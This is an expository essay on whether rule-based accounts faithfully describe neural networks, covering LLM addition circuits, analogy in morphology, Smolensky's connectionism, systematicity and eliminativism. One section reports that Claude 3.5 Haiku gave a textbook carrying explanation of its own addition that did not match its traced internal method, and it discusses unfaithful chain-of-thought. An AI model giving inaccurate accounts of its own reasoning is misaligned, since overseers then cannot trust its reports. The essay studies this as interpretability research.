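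The researchers tested whether the account could predict failures by switching off neurons whose patterns matched a given problem. This did much more harm than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. The test is a targeted version of the damage test, since it requires using the account to predict which problems will suffer, and the result supports the claim that the identified patterns are the ones that matter. It is weaker evidence about the models' spontaneous errors. The account implies that a model will fail when the neurons for a problem are too few or too weak, but it gives no short rule for identifying those problems. The schoolbook method gives more precise predictions, although it describes these models less accurately.

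Nikankin and colleagues use "heuristic" to mean a narrow rule inside the model, whereas in this report it means a description that doesn't match the model's internals. Their bag of heuristics could therefore be a faithful rule-based description. Their findings make "these models add by carrying" a merely heuristic description.

In a second study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activity down into features and traced how the features influenced one another. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other handled the last digits like a look-up table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. As we would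 expect of a causal common factor, the last-digit features were also active in texts with no written sum, such as a list of references where the year of a journal follows from its volume number.

This account and the schoolbook method can predict the same mistake. If the estimate is 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is also the answer someone would get by forgetting the carry. But an estimate of 101 would lead to 105, and forgetting a carry can't make an answer too high. The estimate could also be wrong in a sum like 32 + 53, which has no carry to forget. Counting how often errors are 10 too high or occur in sums without a carry would therefore help distinguish the two accounts, even without looking inside the model.

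In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers on a helix, a line that also winds around circles with periods such as 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. Two of these models were also in the bag-of-heuristics study, but the two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to the angle on a circle of period 10 will respond to answers with a particular last digit, so it will look like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. As with cosets and matrices in S₅, the heuristics may describe the neurons, and the helix the representation that the neurons take as input. The accounts would conflict if the circles had no effect on the neurons, or if the neurons' patterns could not be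 derived from the circles.

In none of this research, including the rotations tried on Llama-3.1-8B, did researchers find the schoolbook method of carrying digits. But all of it concerns models that answer immediately. By 2026, leading models usually do long calculations by writing out steps or running a program, and their accuracy in those cases is little evidence of how the network adds two small numbers internally.

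### A model's description of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the standard textbook explanation, but it doesn't match the two paths the researchers had traced. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method, since it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it and learned to add by being trained to predict correct answers.

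A model's explanation of its own behavior therefore needs the same tests as any other rule-based description. It may be true, but it is only slightly more credible because the network produced it.

When the model writes the steps before the answer, however, later words can depend on the written carry, so the text may be part of the method and not just a report of it. A researcher can test this by changing the carry in the text from 1 to 0 and letting the model continue. If the answer changes from 95 to 85, the model used the written carry. If the answer is still 95, the model either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that models' dependence on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

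### Rule or analogy

A speaker might turn *selfish* into *selfishness* by applying the rule that adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness*, or without a rule, by analogy with familiar words like *foolishness*. Both methods give the same result for an invented adjective in *-ish*, because nearly all similar words take *-ness*. Testing a model on regular cases therefore can't show whether it uses the rule or analogy.

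Valentin Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025) by including adjectives whose noun endings vary. Adjectives in *-able* regularly take *-ity*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but those in *-ous* and *-ive* can take either ending, as in *curiosity* and *seriousness*. They gave invented adjectives of all four kinds to GPT-J, a 2021 model whose training text is public. They then fitted two simpler models to words from that text, one that learns rules and how reliable they are, and one that stores examples and compares new words with them.

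In the model that uses analogy, the preference for an ending depends on the total similarity to the stored words that take it:

P(*-ity*) = S(*-ity*) / (S(*-ity*) + S(*-ness*))

If an invented word in *-ive* has a total similarity of 2 to words that take *-ity* and 0.5 to words that take *-ness*, the model gives *-ity* a probability of 80 per cent. Another word in *-ive*, whose neighbours mostly take *-ness*, might get 30 per cent. A rule for all adjectives in *-ive* would give both words the same probability, unless the rule-based model had also learned a narrower rule for some of them.

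The two models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, but the analogy model matched it much better on *-ous* and *-ive*. Even where the pattern is regular, GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often individual words had occurred in its training text, whereas a general rule should apply as readily to rare words as to common ones. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy rather than by rule.

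The evidence against their rule model is strong because it comes from the variable cases, where the accounts make different predictions. The evidence that GPT-J works by analogy is less complete. Nobody in this study looked inside GPT-J for stored examples or a comparison between them, and a network can respond to similarity without storing individual words, as Rumelhart and McClelland's did through shared weights. A rule learner with finer conditions might also match the variable cases better. A more direct test would be to retrain GPT-J briefly on a new noun for one familiar adjective, say *seriosity* for *serious*. If GPT-J works by analogy, its preference for *-ity* should increase for invented adjectives in proportion to how closely they resemble *serious*, whereas a single rule for *-ous* would increase it equally for all of them.

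## Approximation, implementation and the dispute about cognition

The argument about the past-tense network was about the mind as well as verbs. Classical theories of mind hold that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, so a network that performs a task without any written rules might count against them. How much it counts depends on whether the network implements the rules, lacks them altogether or falls somewhere in between. The hardest case is a network that its equations describe exactly and the rules describe only approximately. Paul Smolensky argued in the late 1980s that the mind is like this.

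### Rules as Newtonian mechanics

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky distinguishes two levels of description. The conceptual level uses concepts people can consciously think about, such as coffee or electrical resistance. The subconceptual level uses the activations of individual units. Each unit stands for something finer than a concept, so a concept is a pattern over many units. Classical theorists look for exact laws at the conceptual level, but Smolensky thinks they hold only at the subconceptual level.

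Someone who knows a computer program can predict its output without knowing anything about the chip. Smolensky's general principle is that one can ignore everything below the highest level that has an exact description. In a symbolic model, that level is the program. His connectionist models can be described exactly only at the level of the units, and rules approximate their behavior as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. He therefore thinks a theory of networks should explain where the rules hold approximately, and why.

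Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, expected rule-based descriptions to approximate conscious rule following closely and intuition only crudely. He imagined a network that understands language and stores sentences of the form "if this condition holds, do that" as patterns of activity. When the condition arises, part of the pattern becomes active, the network's memory restores the rest, and its language mechanism carries out the instruction. With practice, the weights change until the network produces the output before the slower retrieval of the sentence has started.

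On this account, the same rule can describe a novice faithfully and an expert only approximately, even if both give the same answers. Erasing the stored sentences would distinguish the two, because only the novice would fail.

### A network that obeys the laws of circuits

Smolensky's main illustration is a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple electric circuit. They encoded its knowledge by hand instead of training it.

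Suppose a battery with a fixed voltage sends current through two resistors in series, and the second resistance is increased. A person might reason in steps. The total resistance has gone up, so the current goes down, which lowers the voltage across the first resistor. The two voltages still have to add up to the battery's, so the voltage across the second resistor goes up.

In the network, one set of units represents whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. A second set, called knowledge atoms, represents combinations of changes that are physically possible. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, which allows 13 of the 27 combinations of changes in these three quantities, such as "current down, resistance the same, voltage down". No single unit represents the law. Connections between the two sets run both ways, and each is a soft constraint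 that the others can outweigh.

The units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random. A quantity called harmony, H, measures how well a state *s* of the network satisfies all the constraints together. After enough time, the probability of finding the network in that state is proportional to

e^(H(*s*)/T)

where T, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness and gradually falls. If the right answer has a harmony 1 higher than its only rival, the network gives it 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3 per cent at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the right answer becomes certain. With a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always obeys the laws of the circuit.

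The network resembles a symbolic program in its intermediate steps as well as its answers. Many small changes in its units add up to larger decisions, such as settling on "current down", and Smolensky reports that these occur in essentially the same order as the program's inferences.

The network departs from the laws under other conditions. It makes more mistakes when it has too little time, and it gives one of the possible answers when the question leaves something open. When the question contradicts itself, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas a classical logical system can derive anything from a contradiction. Smolensky concludes that "it's really been a quantum system all along" and that it only appeared to follow hard laws.

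That seems too strong for this network. Each law has its own group of knowledge atoms, so removing the atoms for one law should leave the others in force, as the tests for components and breakdown require. The sequence of inferences fits less well. Suppose a researcher holds the current at "up", even though the second resistance has increased. A program that follows the person's steps would infer that the first voltage goes up and the second goes down. In the network, the forced value conflicts with the rest of the question, so the units settle into a compromise. If all the laws count equally, the second voltage may just as well go up, as Ohm's law for that resistor requires. The laws therefore describe this network better than the sequence of inferences, although both fit its normal behaviour.

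Rules fit another of Smolensky's examples more loosely. This network represents 40 features of rooms, and its connections reflect how people described imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven, it settles on a state with a coffee cup and no fireplace. It behaves as though it had a stock description of each type of room, but it has no unit for any type, only states of high harmony that resemble typical bathrooms or offices. Smolensky allows that such stock descriptions may be merely metaphorical.

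### Can an approximate rule explain anything?

In a commentary published with Smolensky's article, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a symbolic theory to be approximately true of a network. The theory might idealise a system that actually follows the rules but sometimes malfunctions, it might be true of one part of a larger system, or it might only get the inputs and outputs right. They argued that Smolensky had left himself only the third meaning, because he denied that the structures in symbolic theories have any causal role in the network. If they did have one, the network would simply implement the theory.

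The circuit network shows another possibility. Its laws do not idealise hidden rule-following, but they predict both its answers and what happens when someone changes the question, including how a change in one quantity affects the others. Newtonian mechanics is explanatory for the same reason. It is strictly false, yet it correctly predicts how a planet's orbit would change if the sun were heavier, and later physics explains why it works at low speeds. A curve drawn through the planet's past positions might be just as accurate but would predict nothing about a heavier sun. An approximate rule can therefore explain a network's behaviour if it gives nearly the right results under interventions, within specifiable conditions.

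Daniel Dennett set a lower standard in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The glider, a group of five cells, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict the grid far more quickly than someone who works out every cell, provided nothing hits the glider. Dennett thought beliefs are real in the same way, as patterns in what people do, even if they don't correspond to separate items in the brain.

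This standard excludes the mapping from a stone's temperatures to a word processor, because the mapping is as long as the list of states it covers. But it doesn't separate faithful rule accounts from heuristic ones. Suppose a network has memorised 10,000 past tenses, and "add *-ed*" with a list of 200 exceptions describes its outputs. The network would contain a real pattern, although no part of it adds *-ed*. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. With a network, there often is such a fact, because researchers can intervene on its parts.

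Pinker and Prince held that rules need not be approximations, since a program describes a computer exactly. Touretzky (1987) explains in *Issues in Symbol Processing* why connectionists thought this comparison unfair. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out a fixed set of instructions, so a description can leave out the transistors and still be exact. A learning procedure only reduces a network's errors, so there seems to be no reason to expect the trained network to have an exact symbolic description.

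Touretzky replies that the networks of the time did tasks too simple to need symbols. He also gives the example of a thermostat, which follows a simple rule: it turns the furnace on if the room is colder than the set temperature and off otherwise. The thermostat contains no written rule, yet this rule describes it exactly. A network with a single unit can learn the same rule, because a straight line on a graph separates the cases where the furnace is on from those where it is off. So training can produce a network that fits a rule exactly, but whether it has done so must be checked for each network. The network that learned addition modulo 113 is closer to Smolensky's picture, because its trigonometric rule omits activity that makes the network slightly less accurate.

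Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* approaches the problem through competence theories, which describe the abstract structure of a solution without specifying which of several algorithms carries it out. Clark calls Smolensky's account "Newtonian" and contrasts it with a "rogue" account, on which part of the system embodies the rules. Both predict behaviour that roughly fits the rules. A Newtonian network deviates from them because of the same soft constraints that produce its regular answers, whereas a rogue network deviates because of another part of the system, so removing that part should make its outputs fit the rules better.

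During training, the network that learned to add modulo 113 had a mechanism that could already add, but memorised answers interfered with it. Smolensky's theory also allows for a network that only partly follows rules, since it could store rules as sentences and also have trained intuitions that don't follow them.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn presented connectionists with a dilemma based on the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports Clark's definition of systematicity, on which a thinker's possible thoughts form a closed set. Someone who can think "A is F" and "B is G" can therefore also think "A is G" and "B is F".

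Classical theories explain this easily, because the two thoughts about John and Mary contain the same symbols in a different arrangement, and the rules that build one can build the other. Suppose instead that a network has one unit for P, one for Q and one for "P and Q". A connection from the third unit to the first lets the network infer P. But the third unit doesn't contain the other two, so someone could just as easily build a network that infers P from "P and Q" but fails to infer Q.

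Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network can't explain systematicity unless its representations have constituents that its processes respond to. But a network with such constituents, they say, merely implements a classical system, so connectionism describes only the hardware of the mind, not thinking.

Stich describes two of Clark's answers. The first is that systematicity might come from what a system has learned, including a systematic public language, and not from its basic design. Clark accepted that this was a hope and not yet an explanation. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later gave the idea some support in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages, each with different word meanings. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did on the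 same test, although it still failed on some kinds of combination it hadn't practised.

Clark's second answer is that the classical side has an equally serious problem. Fodor himself stressed that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, and that symbolic systems cannot cope with the number of possible connections. Networks are good at weighing many considerations at once, but this advantage does not explain systematicity.

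The other horn of the dilemma, that a network merely implements rules, is weaker than it looks, because two systems that implement the same rules can learn at different speeds, make different errors and break down differently. If explaining people's mistakes requires describing the network, the implementation is part of psychology.

### Constituents spread over the same units

Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by giving networks constituents of a different kind. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990), he showed how to store a structure of symbols in a single pattern of activity. Each symbol, or filler, has a vector **f**, and each position in the structure, or role, has a vector **r**. One binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in **f** by every number in **r**, and then adds up the results for all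 the pairs:

S = **f**₁**r**₁ᵀ + **f**₂**r**₂ᵀ + …

Let the vectors (1, 3) and (2, 1) represent John and Mary, and let (1, 1) and (1, −1) represent the roles of lover and loved one. Four units can then represent who loves whom.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mary as loved | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| John loves Mary | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mary loves John | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

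Every unit helps represent both people, but both can be recovered exactly. In "John loves Mary", half the sum of units 1 and 2 is 1, and half the sum of units 3 and 4 is 3, which gives the lover as (1, 3), or John. Half the differences give the loved person as (2, 1), or Mary. Ordinary connections can do this arithmetic. The method also works for longer structures if the role vectors are independent, that is, if none is a weighted sum of the others.

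Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). In a classical system, whenever the symbol for "John loves Mary" is present, so is the symbol for John. In the table, no unit or group of units has John's values when the network represents the whole sentence. They argued that a symbol that isn't present can't cause anything, so only the units' activity causes what the network does. They added that a network could use tensor products and be systematic, but that nothing in the theory requires it to be, whereas a classical system has to be systematic.

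In a 1995 reply, Smolensky accepted that the units, rather than the constituents, cause the network's behaviour. He held that the constituents still explain that behaviour, because one can prove from their structure what the network will output.

He may have conceded too much. Suppose that Ann's vector is (0, 2). Lowering all four units by 1 turns the pattern for "John loves Mary" into 2, −2, 3, 1, which represents "Ann loves Mary". The change affects every unit but alters only the lover. If later connections extract the lover by adding pairs of units, this intervention changes exactly what a symbolic theory predicts. By the standard of causal abstraction, the lover is then a causal variable, even though it has no units of its own. If the later connections ignored those sums, it would not be a causal variable. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that a cause must be a separate physical item,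 but that would also exclude the direction of a magnetic field, which has effects even though no single component of the field determines it.

Their point about necessity is harder to answer. Tensor products make systematicity possible, and training may make it likely, but neither guarantees it. Classical designs don't quite guarantee it either. A symbolic program can contain a rule that accepts *John* only as a subject, so its systematicity depends on the programmer choosing to leave such rules out.

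### Do trained networks use tensor products?

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen and colleagues looked for these structures in networks not designed to contain them. They trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of digits into a single vector and to reproduce the sequence from it. They then trained a second model to imitate those vectors using only sums of fillers bound to roles that the researchers had chosen, such as "first from the left" or "last but one". They gave the second model's vectors to the original network's decoder to test whether it still produced the right sequence.

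With suitable roles, it usually did. How well a given set of roles fitted depended on the network's design and the task. For example, roles based on positions in a tree fitted a network that processed the digits according to a tree structure.

One strength of this method is that the second model learns to match the network's vectors, not the outputs a rule predicts. The second model is therefore less able to supply the answers itself than the flexible maps that could match an algorithm to an untrained network.

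The results for ordinary language were much less favourable. McCoy and colleagues examined four models that others had trained to represent English sentences. They could approximate most of what these models stored by treating a sentence as a bag of words, which can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". More elaborate schemes that gave each word a role helped only slightly. These models were much smaller than current language models and were trained differently, so the result shows only that a network can do useful things with sentences while storing little of their structure.

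In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Paul Soulos and colleagues (2020) used a model that learns the roles, so they did not have to guess them. They applied it to a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The learned roles reproduced the network's vectors closely enough for the network to give the right actions in most cases. Fixed schemes, such as numbering words from the left, did far worse. When the researchers changed the vectors directly, for instance by subtracting the contribution of *jump* in a particular role and adding that of *walk*, the network's actions generally changed as the analysis predicted.

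That experiment is direct evidence that distributed constituents can have effects in a trained network. The command language is tiny and rigidly regular, so training strongly favoured such a solution. The roles were also complicated, because they depended on how each word contributes to the actions, and nobody had derived them in advance from the grammar of the commands. In Pinker and Prince's terms, the result is closer to revising symbolic theory than to implementing an existing one.

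### Exact rules without a classical machine

Reinhard Blutner found an exact relation between networks and logic in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004). He studied Hopfield networks, in which every connection works equally in both directions. Each unit is +1 for true or −1 for false, and the network tends to settle into states of low energy. For units *sᵢ* with connections *wᵢⱼ*, and each pair counted once,

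E = −Σ *wᵢⱼ* *sᵢ* *sⱼ*

A positive connection corresponds to the default "these two are normally both true or both false", and a negative one to "normally exactly one of these is true". The size of the connection is the strength of the default. A satisfied default lowers the energy by its strength and a violated one raises it by the same amount, so

E = 2 × (strength of violated defaults) − (strength of all defaults)

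The states with the lowest energy are therefore exactly those that violate defaults of the least total strength.

Suppose a network has units for "bird", "flies" and "penguin". The connection between "bird" and "flies" is 2, between "penguin" and "flies" −3, and between "penguin" and "bird" 1. If someone fixes "bird" as true, the best state has "flies" true and "penguin" false, which violates only the weakest default. If someone also fixes "penguin" as true, the best state has "flies" false, because this violates the default of strength 2 instead of the one of strength 3. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic.

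Smolensky had treated conclusions of this kind as a mark of soft, subsymbolic processing. Blutner's result shows that a set of symbolic statements can describe them exactly. Each default also corresponds to one connection, so cutting a connection removes one default and leaves the rest. However, the description is exact only for the lowest-energy states, and a Hopfield network can get stuck in a state that changing any single unit wouldn't improve but that isn't the best overall. The logic also doesn't describe the path the network takes to reach a state.

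This case doesn't fit neatly into Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. The rules are exact, but the network doesn't derive one formula from another as a classical machine would. Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that the units for "bird" and "penguin" have no internal structure, so the network lacks systematicity. That is true, but it shows that the dilemma concerns constituents rather than rules in general, because a network without constituents can still be described exactly by rules.

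The second case is a network that learned logic from examples. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes how he, Michael Dawson and their colleagues trained it on 576 short arguments such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three outputs, and had to identify each argument's type and whether the argument was valid. Its units respond most strongly to a particular total input and less to totals above or below it.

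The researchers recorded each hidden unit's activation for every argument. For many units, the activations fell into separate bands, and the researchers looked for what the arguments in each band had in common. One unit had three bands of 192 arguments each, with average activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. These bands matched the words "or", "if … then" and "not both … and". Most other units were less tidy, and one had a band of 456 arguments with nothing in common.

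Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The properties associated with this combination almost matched the textbook rule. The first premise must be an "if … then" statement, the second premise must repeat its first letter, and the conclusion must repeat its second letter. The first letter must also be negated in both places or in neither. The textbook rule requires the same of the second letter, but the network's rule doesn't, because the restricted training set made that check unnecessary.

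The missing check makes the account testable. On "if A then B; A; therefore not B", the textbook rule gives "invalid", but the network's rule would treat the argument like a valid one. Agreement on such cases would be better evidence for the account than agreement on the training set. The bands come from recording activity, so they show what information the units carry, not whether the network uses it. Two of the bands in the tidy unit are only 0.08 apart, and later units may not distinguish them. Swapping the unit's activation between two arguments would show whether they do.

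Berkeley thinks this network gives some reason to regard connectionist networks as symbolic after all, but he recognises that this depends on how "symbol" is defined. The bands are symbols if a symbol is anything that stands for something, but not if symbols must also combine into larger structures, as David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau proposed. So the network contains something close to a textbook rule of logic but lacks the kind of symbols that classical systems apply such rules to.

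### Beliefs without separate parts

If rule-based accounts can be merely heuristic, so can everyday explanations of people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right models of memory, then beliefs do not exist, a view called eliminativism. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism.

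Their first premise, which they call propositional modularity, is that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion.

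Their second premise is that some networks have no such separate states. They trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". It also judged "cats have legs" correctly, though it hadn't been trained on that statement. They then trained another network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights throughout, and no separate part of the second stored the added belief. In either network, many weights and hidden units help produce each answer, and each weight helps store information about many statements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask which stored statement was active on a given occasion.

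They also dispute the comparison with physics. The change from Newtonian to quantum mechanics arguably kept most of the things that the older theory was about, but when physicists gave up the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, they concluded that there was no such fluid. Ramsey and colleagues think that we would likewise conclude that there are no beliefs.

One reply is that the network might store its statements separately in some unnoticed way. Ramsey and colleagues concede that this would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to find such a code. Researchers could now search for a change to the weights that reverses the answer to "dogs have fur" and leaves the other 15 alone. Such a change probably exists, because the network has 73 adjustable numbers, counting thresholds, and only 16 answers to constrain. Finding it would show that the network can lose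 one belief at a time, as common sense expects of people, but not that the network stored the belief separately before the change, for the same reason that a successful edit to a language model doesn't show this.

A second reply is that a belief is the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the hidden units. But people hold beliefs they aren't thinking about, and a network has only one pattern at a time. A third reply is that a belief is the disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition lasts when the pattern is absent, but Ramsey and colleagues object that one disposition can't be active while another is inactive, because the dispositions of such a network can't be separated.

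Clark answered that a belief is a cause if the person would have acted differently without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have reasoned from his belief about the hotel and reached the same conclusion.

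Spare causes also complicate ablation in language models, but researchers can remove the original cause while holding the substitute at its earlier activity. The equivalent test for Clouseau would be to remove the train belief, keep the hotel belief idle and see whether he still drew the conclusion. This would answer Stich's objection, but only in a system where someone can hold one belief fixed while changing another, and Ramsey and colleagues doubt that their networks allow this.

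Other critics reject the first premise. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour one can reliably predict by assigning it sensible beliefs and desires has them, whatever is inside it. No discovery about a network's insides could then count against beliefs. One objection is that this view would give beliefs to a robot that looked up every response in an enormous table. Clark avoids this by requiring a believer to be conscious and able to judge that it has misapplied a concept. Stich objects that his cat probably couldn't make such a judgement. He adds that philosophers can't settle by reflection alone what ordinary people assume about beliefs.

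Stich later doubted the form of the argument. Even if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are none. Early astronomers were wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Inferring that a theory's objects don't exist because the theory is false requires a further theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to something that fits almost everything people believe about it, nearly any mistake would imply that the object doesn't exist. But if it refers to whatever lies behind its original use, it is hard to see how we could conclude that anything doesn't exist, even caloric. Stich suspected that in cases like this there is often no fact of the matter.

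Researchers can agree on which parts of a network respond to an intervention, and how, while disagreeing about whether to call the result a rule or a belief. This is a good reason to ask whether a rule account is faithful instead of whether the network "really has" a rule.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for the classical view that human thought is symbolic used to be that people combine ideas freely, come up with new ones and learn quickly. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake, Tom McCoy and colleagues argue that modern networks have similar abilities, so these abilities are no longer evidence that the mind works with symbols. They still think symbolic theories are important for describing the problems that minds have to solve, because the networks learn mostly from text and code, which are products of symbolic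 systems. In their view, a grammar could be the right account of what a speaker has to learn without being an account of how the speaker's brain works.

The argument is about what the evidence supports and leaves open what is inside the networks. If a network succeeds because training has given it symbolic mechanisms, its success is no evidence against them. Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb (who also co-wrote the paper by Griffiths and colleagues) and others reported signs of such mechanisms in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a language model a few examples of a pattern of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA, and had it complete a new example. Some attention heads in the early layers represented each token's place in the pattern, whatever the token was. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next place, and later heads retrieved the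 token that belonged there. This resembles a rule with variables, and interventions on the heads supported that interpretation. The simple programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers in 2026 also suggest that training can produce symbolic mechanisms.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended classical theories with other evidence in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They argued that experiments on perception, infants and animals support a language of thought, an inner code with separate symbols that can fill different roles. Infants and animals can't have acquired such a code from a huge collection of human text. If language models have a similar code, they may have learned it from the structure of that text, so finding it in them would not show how it arises in a mind that has never read anything.
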